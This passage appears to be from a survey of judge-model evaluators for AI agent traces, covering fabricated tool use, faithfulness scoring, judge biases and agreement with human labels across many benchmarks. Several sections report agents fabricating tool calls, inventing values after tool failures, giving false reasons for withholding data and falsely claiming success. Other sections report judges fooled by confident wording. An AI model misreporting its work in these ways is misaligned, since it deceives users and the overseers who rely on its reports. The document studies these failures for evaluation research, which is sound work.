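| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 59.5% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 76% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 61% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 85% | 11% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 86% | 10.5% | 12% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 88% | 8% | 8% |
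| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 70% | 6.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |

The judge also flagged 96.4% of the cases that the rule flagged, but the rule missed about a third of the cases that the judge flagged. Nobody has yet checked either set of labels by hand.

These rates depend partly on the software that ran the agents. It let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same message, then accepted the answer without running the tool. This happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this setup, but in 93.5% when Gurram used the model's built-in function calling. Most current agents use built-in function calling, and the models in the table are old, so the high figures probably overstate the problem today.

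Fabricated tool use should be among the easier grounding faults to detect, because no tool result supports the answer. But the evaluator needs a log of the calls the software executed. If it has only the agent's text, a request that never ran can look like a real call.

### Tool results that contradict a model's guess

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether agents use a tool result that differs from what they would probably guess. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 tasks, the agent needs a tool, which returns an unexpected value. For example, a stock-price tool might return $247.83 when the model's training data suggests about $180. The other 250 tasks need no tool. The unexpected values are invented, so the benchmark rewards answers based on the tool's result even when those answers would be false in the real world.

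A rule-based classifier and two large judge models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, each label every run. The majority label decides, and the classifier breaks three-way ties. The labels separate agents that skipped the tool, ignored its result, or added invented data. The judges' instructions allow rounding and reformatting, such as "5h 47m" for 347 minutes. As a result, a finance answer can count as correct even if it breaks the agent's instruction not to round or convert unless the user asks.

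The best of 19 agent models, Grok-4.3, used tools correctly in 86.3% of the tasks that needed a tool. Most failures were skipped tool calls. Apart from two Llama models, no agent ignored a result in more than 5.5% of these tasks or added invented data in more than 2.4%. Agents in real use may well do worse, since each task involves a single question and the finance prompt includes an instruction, in capital letters, to treat the tool's value as the truth.

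Soni does not report that people checked the labels, so the evidence for the labels is agreement among the graders. Kappa was 0.77 between the two judges and about 0.65 between each judge and the classifier. The judges together overruled the classifier in 8.4% of cases. Soni suggests this was typically because the classifier had rejected a correct value in a different format. The two judges may also make the same mistakes, since they used the same rubric.

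Agreement between the three graders varied by domain, with a kappa of 0.51 in finance, 0.64 in law, 0.67 in medicine, 0.71 in cybersecurity and 0.78 in real estate. Finance also had the highest rate of ignored results, with a median of 12.2% across 17 models, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may have stronger priors about share prices and company valuations. But the domain rates come from the classifier alone, and large financial figures are easy to reformat, so some answers counted as ignoring the results may be faithful ones that the classifier misclassified.

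### Faithfulness scores on specialist text

*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package in which GPT-4o-mini carries out the Ragas procedure. The researchers compared the model's verdicts with two people's on answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. All three judged the same claims against the same retrieved text.

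| Source text | Claims | Two people: agreement (kappa) | Judge and people: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 131 | 95.4% (0.60) | 90.1% (0.26) |
| Policy | 175 | 95.4% (0.62) | 93.1% (−0.01) |
| Fiction | 77 | 96.1% (0.75) | 90.3% (0.30) |

Rehman and colleagues call the agreement strong to very strong, and attribute the low kappas to the small number of unsupported claims. That small number helps explain the low kappas, but the purpose of a grounding evaluator is to find unsupported claims. The published figures for the policy text are consistent with the judge flagging only one of 175 claims. The two people flagged about 11 on average, and the judge's one flag was not among them. An evaluator that passed every claim would have agreed with people slightly more often than the judge did. On anatomy, the judge flagged roughly 11 claims and people about eight, with only about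 three in common.

GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and it had also written the answers it was judging. A newer judge did better in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), where two experts scored 50 answers from general-knowledge datasets. Scores from Ragas with GPT-5.1 correlated with each expert's scores at 0.77 or higher, although the two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.96. This is encouraging for strong judge models, but the questions didn't require specialist knowledge.

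*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) tested a judge model, Qwen3-32B, on 100 answers from a working system. Three people rated the answers' faithfulness at 4.78 out of 5 on average and the judge averaged 4.82, but their scores for individual answers correlated only moderately (0.59). Here again, too few answers were bad to show how many bad ones the judge would find.

People may also disagree about long medical answers. In a pilot for *MedRAGChecker* (2026), annotators who rated whole answers agreed poorly, so its main human studies looked at individual claims and at cases where the checker's decision flipped. On those flipped cases, checking against a biomedical knowledge source raised agreement with people by 6.4 percentage points. Such a source can also show that a grounded claim is false, which is useful but doesn't test grounding.

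*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) gives a much less favorable figure for the agreement between Ragas and people, a "harmonic mean of only 0.55". Roig took the figure from a 2024 post on the technology blog of the company Beatrust, and doesn't give the sample size, the type of text, or the numbers the mean combines. A harmonic mean normally combines precision and recall, not correlations, so it is unclear what 0.55 measures, and it shouldn't be used as an estimate of Ragas's accuracy.

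### Missing, damaged and very long tool results

A tool can run successfully and still return nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as a bank balance or a blood test result, then had the tool return an unusable response. Over 688 tasks, 14.1% of the agent's answers were dishonest, meaning they stated a value without support or gave a false reason for withholding it.

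The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". It was 23.3% for corrupted values, 18.6% for outdated or unavailable ones and 3.5% for responses cut off before the value.

Some of these answers would wrongly pass a simple grounding check. If the tool returns `#Zx!!` as the balance and the agent reports a balance of `#Zx!!`, the claim matches the tool result. An outdated balance also matches if the agent repeats it. The evaluator has to check whether the tool result is usable before comparing the claim with it.

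Sethi and colleagues' own judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all ten fabrications in a sample labelled by one person. This is a good result, but the sample is so small that a judge that misses a quarter of fabrications would still find all ten about 6% of the time. The judge did badly on refusals where the tool did not offer the requested information. It labelled ten such refusals dishonest, and the person agreed with none of those labels. To judge whether "I can't look that up" is true, an evaluator needs the tool's description as well as its output.

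Prompting the agent differently can make the evaluator's job easier. Sethi and colleagues told the agent to write a line before each answer stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. Code can read this line without a judge model. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, and when the agent reported a failure, its answer was honest more than 99.6% of the time.

An evaluator can also fail to receive all the evidence in the trace. If the trace is cut off, a grounding evaluator would probably reject correct claims whose support lies beyond the cut-off, as Ma and colleagues' judges did with argument values. If a missing log makes whole checks impossible, the evaluator can instead accept answers it should reject. Gurram's validator accepted 41.5% of 1,040 runs with the full record but 49.4% when it could check only the values in the answer. Missing evidence may also explain why Microsoft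 advises against using its Groundedness evaluator with several search tools.

Giving the judge the whole trace avoids cut-offs, but the judge may be less accurate on such a long input. Roig tested how well 33 models answered questions about business documents in their input, a task similar to a judge's search for evidence. The best models exceeded 80% accuracy when the documents totaled 32,000 tokens (fragments of words) and did noticeably worse with more. GLM-4.6's accuracy fell from 70.9% at 128,000 tokens to 26.6% at 200,000, a length it officially supports.

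Roig also found that a model can be good at finding facts in documents and still invent others. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.1% of questions correctly when the documents contained the answer, but made up an answer to 17.3% of questions when they didn't. GLM-4.5 did so for 2.1%. A judge with DeepSeek-V3.1's tendency to invent answers could find support for a claim that has none, so a team choosing a judge for long traces should test it on unsupported claims in traces as long as its own agent produces.

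## Which biases does the judge model bring?

A judge model is biased when its verdict shifts with something that shouldn't affect it, such as the length of a trace or the agent's tone. Biases are more regular than the errors a judge makes simply because a long trace is hard to read. An overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal them, and the harm they do in a domain depends on how often the irrelevant feature occurs there.

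### Five biases and how to measure them

Early work on these biases concerned chatbots. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that judge models favoured answers based on their position, length and similarity to the judge's own writing. The table lists two more biases that matter for agents.

| Bias | Meaning | How to measure it | Can it affect a single pass/fail verdict? |
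|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The judge favours an output for coming first or second | Swap the two outputs and count changed verdicts | No |
| Length | The judge rewards or punishes length regardless of content | Add padding that contains nothing new | Yes |
| Self-preference | The judge is easier on outputs from its own model or model family | Compare its errors on its own family's outputs and on others' | Yes |
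| Authority | The judge trusts confident wording or a cited source over the evidence | Add a citation, an expert's opinion or a claim of success | Yes |
| Leniency | The judge passes faulty work more readily than it fails sound work | Compare the share of faults missed with the false-alarm rate | Yes |

Most pre-built evaluators grade one trace at a time, so they cannot have position bias, which is favoring an answer because of the order in which the answers are shown. This bias matters when a team uses a judge to choose between two versions of its agent.

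A verdict can also change when the input stays the same. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore count the verdicts that change after an irrelevant edit and subtract those that change when the judge is rerun on the same prompt. In their tests on pairs of chatbot answers, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by this measure for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two from 2024.

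Some judge models still show position bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, although that figure includes random changes. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias, even though it also had one of the highest repeatability scores (0.992). It chose the same position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time.

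Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, with every judge below 0.011. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five 2026 models marked down a better answer when it contained padding. These findings can both be true, because a judge that rewards useful detail and penalizes padding may show no overall correlation with length. The padding test is more informative because it changes nothing else in the answer.

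### Confident agents and lenient judges

Authority bias and leniency are harder to separate in agent traces, because a failed agent often reports success. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Wrong passes outnumbered wrong failures three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. This ratio also depends on how many runs in the test had failed, so it doesn't measure leniency alone. The verdicts depended much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. A few judges, including GPT-5.2, tended to be strict.

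*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that three judge models gave agents failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agents used the language of success than when they admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. On τ²-Bench, no judge scored above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from true ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wrong labels may partly explain these low scores, since experts have found sound runs that τ²-Bench's grader rejected.

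Claims from other people can have a similar effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could gather evidence themselves by inserting opinions about the result into their input. A claim stated as fact ("this run failed") changed verdicts far more than a request to check for failure, and a claim attributed to a domain expert changed them most. On four of five datasets, claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than claims of success did. An insurer's traces may well contain such claims, for example a note that a senior adjuster considers a payment wrong.

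A judge's explanation is unlikely to reveal its bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels attributing a text to an expert, a human or a language model shifted verdicts, but the judges' written reasons mentioned the label in barely over 2% of cases.

Judges also differ in how strict they are overall. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed every step that judge models had flagged in τ-bench retail traces.

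| Judge | Steps flagged | Flags that the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 425 | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 375 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 204 | 11% |

With low reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B flagged more than twice as many steps as Qwen3-235B on the same traces, so changing the judge model could double a team's reported fault rate. The experts agreed that there was a real fault at 314 of the steps flagged by GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning, 245 of those it flagged with low reasoning, and 182 of those flagged by Qwen3-235B. The high-reasoning judge had the highest recall of the three, but its actual recall is unknown because the experts did not search for faults that every judge had missed.

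### Does a judge favour its own family?

Pisupati and colleagues also tested self-preference, using one agent from the GPT-OSS family and one from the Qwen family. None of the judges flagged its own family's agent significantly less often. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the GPT-OSS judges don't favour their own family, because that family's agent appeared to make more mistakes, which would raise the number of flags and could hide some favouritism.

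The experts' labels separate deserved flags from undeserved ones. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning raised 38 undeserved flags against the Qwen agent and 23 against the GPT-OSS agent. The counts were nearly equal for the same judge with low reasoning (91 and 89) and for the Qwen judge (10 and 12). The gap with high reasoning may be due to chance.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in judges of customer-service dialogues. It was strongest in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller in GPT-5. The Llama and Qwen judges were also more generous to agents in general. They ranked dialogues in nearly the same order as people did, but their scores for the agent's treatment of the customer were off by about 0.7 points on average on a five-point scale, twice GPT-5's error. With a fixed pass threshold, an error of that size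 can matter more than self-preference.

### BabelJudge damages a trace on purpose

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests a judge for bias without human labels. It starts from a good answer or a correct agent trace and damages a copy in a known way. The judge then compares the two versions twice, once in each order, and should choose the original both times. The paper defines nine kinds of damage for agent traces, shown here with examples from the kettle refund.

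| Name in BabelJudge | Damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `argument_corrupt` | Changes one argument value | Refunds $45 instead of $38 |
| `tool_name_swap` | Substitutes another tool from the same trace | Calls `look_up_order` in place of `issue_refund` |
| `hallucinated_tool` | Inserts a call to an invented tool | Calls `inspect_kettle`, which doesn't exist |
| `missing_required_arg` | Removes a required argument | Leaves out the amount |
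| `extra_spurious_arg` | Adds a meaningless argument | Adds `colour: blue` |
| `drop_intermediate_step` | Removes a step before the last one | Skips the order look-up |
| `corrupt_tool_result` | Alters what a tool returned | Garbles the order record |
| `early_termination` | Cuts the trace at its midpoint | Stops after the look-up |
| `step_pad` | Repeats steps needlessly | Looks up the order four times |

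KC names three biases that these tests could reveal. Argument blindness is a failure to notice wrong argument values. Hallucination blindness is a failure to notice a call to an undefined tool. Trajectory-length bias, which `step_pad` tests for, is a preference for the longer trace even when the extra steps add nothing.

These agent tests are only a proposal, and KC reports no results for them. Some of the damage may also be harmless. For example, if an agent looks up the order a second time to confirm the refund, removing the second lookup leaves a sound trace.

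The published results concern text answers and a single small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. For each of four languages, KC took ten answers and damaged them in five ways: cutting the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names and repeating sentences. With two levels of severity and both orders, that makes 200 verdicts per language. A formula combines the results:

reliability = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × order consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |position bias|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2 × length susceptibility − 1))

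Accuracy is the share of verdicts, excluding ties, that favor the original. Order consistency is the share of pairs that receive the same verdict in both orders. Position bias is the original's win rate when it comes first minus its win rate when it comes second. Length susceptibility is the share of padded copies that the judge preferred to the original.

| Language | Accuracy | Order consistency | Position bias | Length susceptibility | Reliability |
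|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.815 | 0.630 | +0.070 | 0.075 | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.670 | +0.090 | 0.250 | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.640 | −0.040 | 0.175 | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.480 | −0.080 | 0.175 | 0.550 |

For English, the formula gives (0.489 + 0.252) × 0.944 = 0.700. The verdict changed with the order in 37% of English pairs, but the position bias was only 7 points because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

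The length penalty did not affect any of these scores, because it applies only when the judge prefers more than half of the padded copies. In Hindi the judge preferred a quarter of them and received no penalty. The table shows a gap between Hindi and Swahili of 16.4 points for reliability and 17.5 for accuracy, although KC argues that the reliability score reveals the wider gap. The judge clearly did worse in Swahili, but ten answers per language are too few to give much weight to the small differences among the other three languages or to KC's proposed minimum score of 0.65 for using a judge.

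### Damaged traces and single verdicts

Damaged traces can also test an evaluator that grades one trace at a time. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer support desk for refunds and a script that always follows the correct procedure. A program changed one step of a correct run and replayed it, producing 300 faulty traces of six kinds alongside 100 clean ones. The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of faulty traces that a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags.

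| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, given only the request and reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| The same, majority of three runs | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

Llama has the best recall and is useless, because it flagged 397 of the 400 traces. The clean originals make this obvious.

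Even the judge that checked every step rarely compared the final reply with the evidence. Fifty traces ended with an invented statement in one of four wordings. The judge caught all eight traces that used one wording, an apology with a voucher, but only one of the 42 that used the other three. It accepted a reply in which the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned a subscription. An evaluator like this would probably also miss the promise that the kettle money will arrive tomorrow.

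The models are small and old, and planted faults may be unusually easy to find. When Mohammadi let a real model run the support desk, 13 of its 60 runs stopped too early. The judge caught 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops.

### The same input, a different verdict

Mohammadi later ran the same prompts on a newer version of the software that hosts the model. The judge that checked every step gave the same verdict as before on 392 of 400 traces, while the judge that saw only the request and reply did so on 289. Updating the hosting software can therefore change an evaluator's results even when the model and prompt stay the same.

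Repeating judgments of chatbot answers gives a similar range. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 comparisons, with randomness set to zero. The verdict was the same every time for 40 of them. The test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is closer to a pass/fail evaluator's task, because the judge decided whether one answer met one criterion. The judge's verdict stayed the same on repetition in 71 of 82 cases (87%).

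Repeated runs can average out this kind of noise, though it may take many. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability.

### Swapping, switching and voting

Asking the judge to compare two traces in both orders and averaging the results removes position bias by design, but it takes twice as many judge calls. The method doesn't help an evaluator that sees only one trace.

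Choosing a judge from a different model family than the agent's should reduce self-preference, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The errors of models from different families were nearly as correlated (0.39 on average) as those of models from the same family (0.44). The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

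Correlated errors limit what a vote can achieve. Suppose three judges each err on 20% of traces. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%.

If the three judges always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time and the extra judges only add cost. Real panels fall between this case and full independence. In a simple model where the judges share one verdict on some traces and err independently on the rest, a correlation of 0.39 gives an error rate of about 14%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for votes by copies of one Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, the simple model gives an error rate of 19.5%.

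Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth when its judges make correlated errors. For *k* judges with an average error correlation *φ*, the number of effective votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), which for this panel is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

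A panel can still help a team that doesn't know which judge is best. The nine individual judges averaged 67.5%, so the vote was 4.5 points better than picking one at random. Kohli did not test agent traces, but the six-judge panel in *AgentJudgeBench* also did no better than its best member. In Mohammadi's test, voting across three runs tripled the running time without improving recall. All three runs had missed 32 of the 42 invented statements that the vote missed.

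### When a harmless bias starts to matter

Suppose an evaluator wrongly flags 5% of sound traces with up to ten steps and 30% of longer ones. At the shop, where only 4% of sound traces are long, its false-alarm rate is 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 30% = 6%. Insurance claims need more look-ups, so perhaps 70% of sound traces there are long, and the rate becomes 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 30% = 22.5%. The evaluator has the same bias against long traces in both places, but the shop has so few of them that it would hardly notice.

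Mohammadi's results include a real example of this. The judge that saw only the request and reply wrongly flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. It flagged none of 50 correct runs in which the agent referred the customer to a human because the return window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Its false-alarm rate would be very high at a company that mostly grants refunds and close to zero at one that mostly refuses them.

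The best judge can also differ between domains. In Pisupati and colleagues' data, the experts fully accepted 63% of Qwen3-235B's criticisms of retail agents but 43% of its criticisms of data-science agents. For GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning, the figures were 58% and 60%. The data-science samples are small (44 and 55 criticisms), but a team that chose its judge from the retail results would have chosen Qwen3-235B, which did worse on data science.

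## Does agreement with people hold in a new domain?

Several studies from 2026 report that judge models agree with people on about 95% of verdicts about agents' work. Most of these judges used criteria written for the particular task, which a pre-built evaluator doesn't have for a customer's live traffic. Much less evidence exists about judges that apply the same general criteria to every run, and in one company's test such judges agreed with people only about 60% of the time.

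### Four studies with mostly high agreement

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest agreement with people. The benchmark has 842 tasks in five broad fields, including technology, business and creative work. Each task has one checklist for the finished work and another for the steps the agent should take. The judge, GPT-5.5, matched human verdicts on about 96% of 941 checklist decisions (kappa 0.90) for runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 of the tasks. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often (3.3%) as each did with people (3.4% and 3.6%).

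In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), agents operate a simulated iPhone for a fictional owner whose requests leave out details, such as which restaurant is "my usual". The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of criteria in 100 runs and on 97% of verdicts about whether the whole task had succeeded.

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, used GPT-4.1 to judge agents that serve airline customers or handle phone tasks such as messages and reminders. When the agent ran on GPT-5, kappa was 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.92 on the phone tasks. With three other agent models, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.94.

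*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the most carefully collected human labels. Its agents read images, such as a photo of an event poster, and act on them with more than 500 tools. Three experts independently labelled the same 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the majority label became the standard. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the majority label on 86% of runs, not far below the 89% average agreement between pairs of experts (kappa 0.78).

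| Benchmark | Judge model | Human labels | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillForgeBench* | GPT-5.5 | 941 decisions on 50 tasks | 96% | 0.90–0.91 |
| *iPrefBench* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 runs, one person per run | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | GPT-4.1 | 27–42 subgoals per test | Not reported | 0.60–0.94 |
| *MM-ToolSandBox* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 runs, three people per run | 86% | 0.71 |

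### What the judges knew in advance

One task in *iPrefBench* shows how much information a judge can be given. The phone's owner says that a friend paid for both their tickets to a show and asks the agent to pay the friend back. The correct payment is $85 to Theo Nguyen. The agent has to ask the owner for these details, but the judge receives them in advance, along with the owner's profile and the criteria for the task. If the agent guesses $80 without asking, the judge only has to compare two numbers. A general evaluator would have to notice that nothing in the trace supports the amount, and could not know the right one.

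The other three studies also gave their judges material written for each task. Chong and colleagues wrote short grading notes, such as "Agent should cancel reservation K1NW8N." For *SkillForgeBench*, an agent did each task twice, once with a file of expert instructions and once without, and a model drafted criteria from the differences between the two attempts. Two experts then split up compound criteria, removed trivial ones and added explicit conditions for passing. The judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* applied five general criteria, such as whether the agent avoided unintended actions, but it also received the conditions for completing each task.

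The difference is easy to see in the refund and insurance examples.

| General criterion in a template | Criterion written for the task |
|---|---|
| Did the agent choose a suitable tool? | Did the agent call `issue_refund`? |
| Are the arguments correct? | Did the agent refund $38 on order 4417? |
| Did the agent act appropriately? | Did the agent wait for the surveyor's report before paying for water damage? |

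With a general criterion, the judge must first work out what the agent should have done, whereas a task-specific criterion already states it. High agreement with people on task-specific criteria is therefore good evidence that a judge can check a stated condition, but weak evidence that it can work out the condition itself in an unfamiliar domain.

Extra information doesn't guarantee better verdicts, however. In ServiceNow's *AgentJudgeBench*, giving judges a correct plan raised some judges' scores and lowered others'. None of the four studies ran its judges without the task-specific material, so they can't show how much of the agreement depended on it.

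The judge in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a general template. The benchmark uses real queries from Alibaba's map service. For queries the agent can solve, the judge scores each run from 1 to 5 on the same few dimensions, such as planning, use of tool results and presentation. The paper reports human agreement of 95–97% on labels that sort the queries by whether the agent can answer them alone, needs to ask the user something, or cannot answer them at all. This figure does not measure the judge's accuracy.

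### How the researchers counted agreement

In the study by Chong and colleagues, annotators could label a subgoal as a success, a failure or ambiguous. The researchers counted every ambiguous case as agreement with the judge, and they don't report how many there were. Even a few can matter. Suppose a judge passes 30 of 40 subgoals and fails 10. A person agrees with 26 of the passes, disagrees with two and finds two unclear. They agree with seven of the failures, disagree with one and find two unclear.

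| Treatment of the four unclear cases | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as agreement | 92.5% | 0.81 |
| Leave them out | 91.7% | 0.77 |
| Count them as disagreement | 82.5% | 0.55 |

Leaving out the unclear cases is probably the fairest way to test the judge, but the result then covers only the clear ones. A new domain may well have more unclear cases, at least until its experts agree on how to handle them.

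The samples in this study are also very small. A kappa of 0.92 on 31 subgoals is consistent with a single disagreement, and a second would have lowered it to about 0.84.

Ma and colleagues avoided both problems, but they deliberately gave the annotators the same instructions, criteria and information as the judge. This is a sensible way to test whether the judge applies a standard as people would, but it cannot reveal mistakes in the standard. If the insurer's criteria don't mention the surveyor's report, the judge and the annotators may agree perfectly in approving a premature payment. An experienced claims handler grading from their own knowledge would fail the same run. Ma and colleagues' annotators were experts in building tool-calling agents, which suits their benchmark of everyday phone tasks but wouldn't be enough for insurance claims.

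In *iPrefBench*, two annotators labelled 50 runs each, with no overlap. The study therefore can't show how often two people would have agreed, or whether 95.7% is close to the best a judge could do.

Another detail to check is whether a percentage refers to single criteria or whole runs. Checklists in *SkillForgeBench* have about eight criteria on average. If a judge gets 3.5% of criteria wrong and its errors are independent, the share of checklists with at least one wrong verdict is

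1 − 0.965⁸ = 0.25, or 25%.

Many of these errors won't change the overall result, because a run that fails one criterion often fails another. In *iPrefBench*, agreement on whole tasks was slightly higher than on single criteria. But a team that wants to know which step went wrong will notice errors that don't show in a pass/fail verdict.

### Similar agreement, different errors

Ma and colleagues tested three other judge models on the same 100 runs, 56 of which the experts had judged faulty. In the next table, the event to detect is a faulty run. The last column shows what agreement would be if only 5% of runs were faulty and each judge kept the same error rates.

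| Judge model | Agreement in the test | Recall | False-alarm rate | Agreement at 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 82% | 7% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 96% | 27% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 96% | 41% | 61% |

Qwen and Claude look almost equally good in the test. In a domain with few faults, Claude's agreement would be 19 points lower because it wrongly fails many sound runs. Ma and colleagues chose Claude because they preferred to underestimate agents' success, which is reasonable for a benchmark. A support team that has to read every flagged run would probably prefer Qwen. The error rates could also change in a new domain.

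The same Claude model did much worse when it graded the simulated user, a language model that plays the customer, in the same runs. It caught four of the 10 runs in which a person found the simulated user's behaviour faulty and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 90. Agreement was 77%, below the 90% that passing every run would have given, and kappa was only 0.14. A good result for one evaluator is therefore little reason to trust another that uses the same judge model.

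Changing the judge model can also change how strict the grading is. In *SkillForgeBench*, people found that Opus 4.8, with the expert instructions, met every criterion for the finished work on 54% of the 50 tasks. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the pass rate was 52% in one run and 56% in the other. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge and the same criteria, it was 30%. Sonnet passed 15 tasks and people passed 27, so its verdict must have differed from theirs on at least 12.

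Both judges ranked the three agents they graded in the same order, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the criteria are robust. This is reassuring for comparing agents, but a company that monitors one agent against a fixed pass rate would get very different results from each judge, even with carefully written criteria. The same could happen with several commercial products that let customers choose the judge model.

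### Harder tasks and unfamiliar systems

*PAUSE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a simulated personal health service in which the assistant has 50 tools. Easy tasks involve looking up health data and logs. Hard tasks add steps such as booking a clinical appointment, and may require the assistant to notice that a data source isn't connected. The judges received a list of targets for each task and a summary of a successful run.

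| Judge model | Agreement on easy tasks | Agreement on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.1% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.2% | 77.1% |

The smallest judge dropped the most on hard tasks, but only by 3.1 points, and the choice of judge mattered more than task difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini tended to judge a run on its own and neglect the task-specific summary of the successful run.

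These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how many runs people labelled or how many of those runs were faulty. The best agents complete more than 90% of the easy tasks. If most of the labelled runs on easy tasks came from these agents, a judge that passed every one would have agreed with people more often than any judge in the table.

One agent failure in *PAUSE* shows why knowledge of a particular system matters. A user wanted to compare the calories in their meals with a daily goal of 2,300. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the meal total from a field called `calories.total`, which records calories burned. A grounding evaluator could easily pass the answer because the number appears in the tool result, but someone who knows the health service would see the mistake.

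Judging single steps is harder still. For *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labelling agents' work on 305 long computer tasks. Each task has an average of about nine subgoals that build on one another. For every step, the annotators marked which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. An experienced reviewer independently labelled the same steps, which provides a human baseline.

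The table shows macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. The judge is Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, at its highest reasoning setting.

| Question about each step | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
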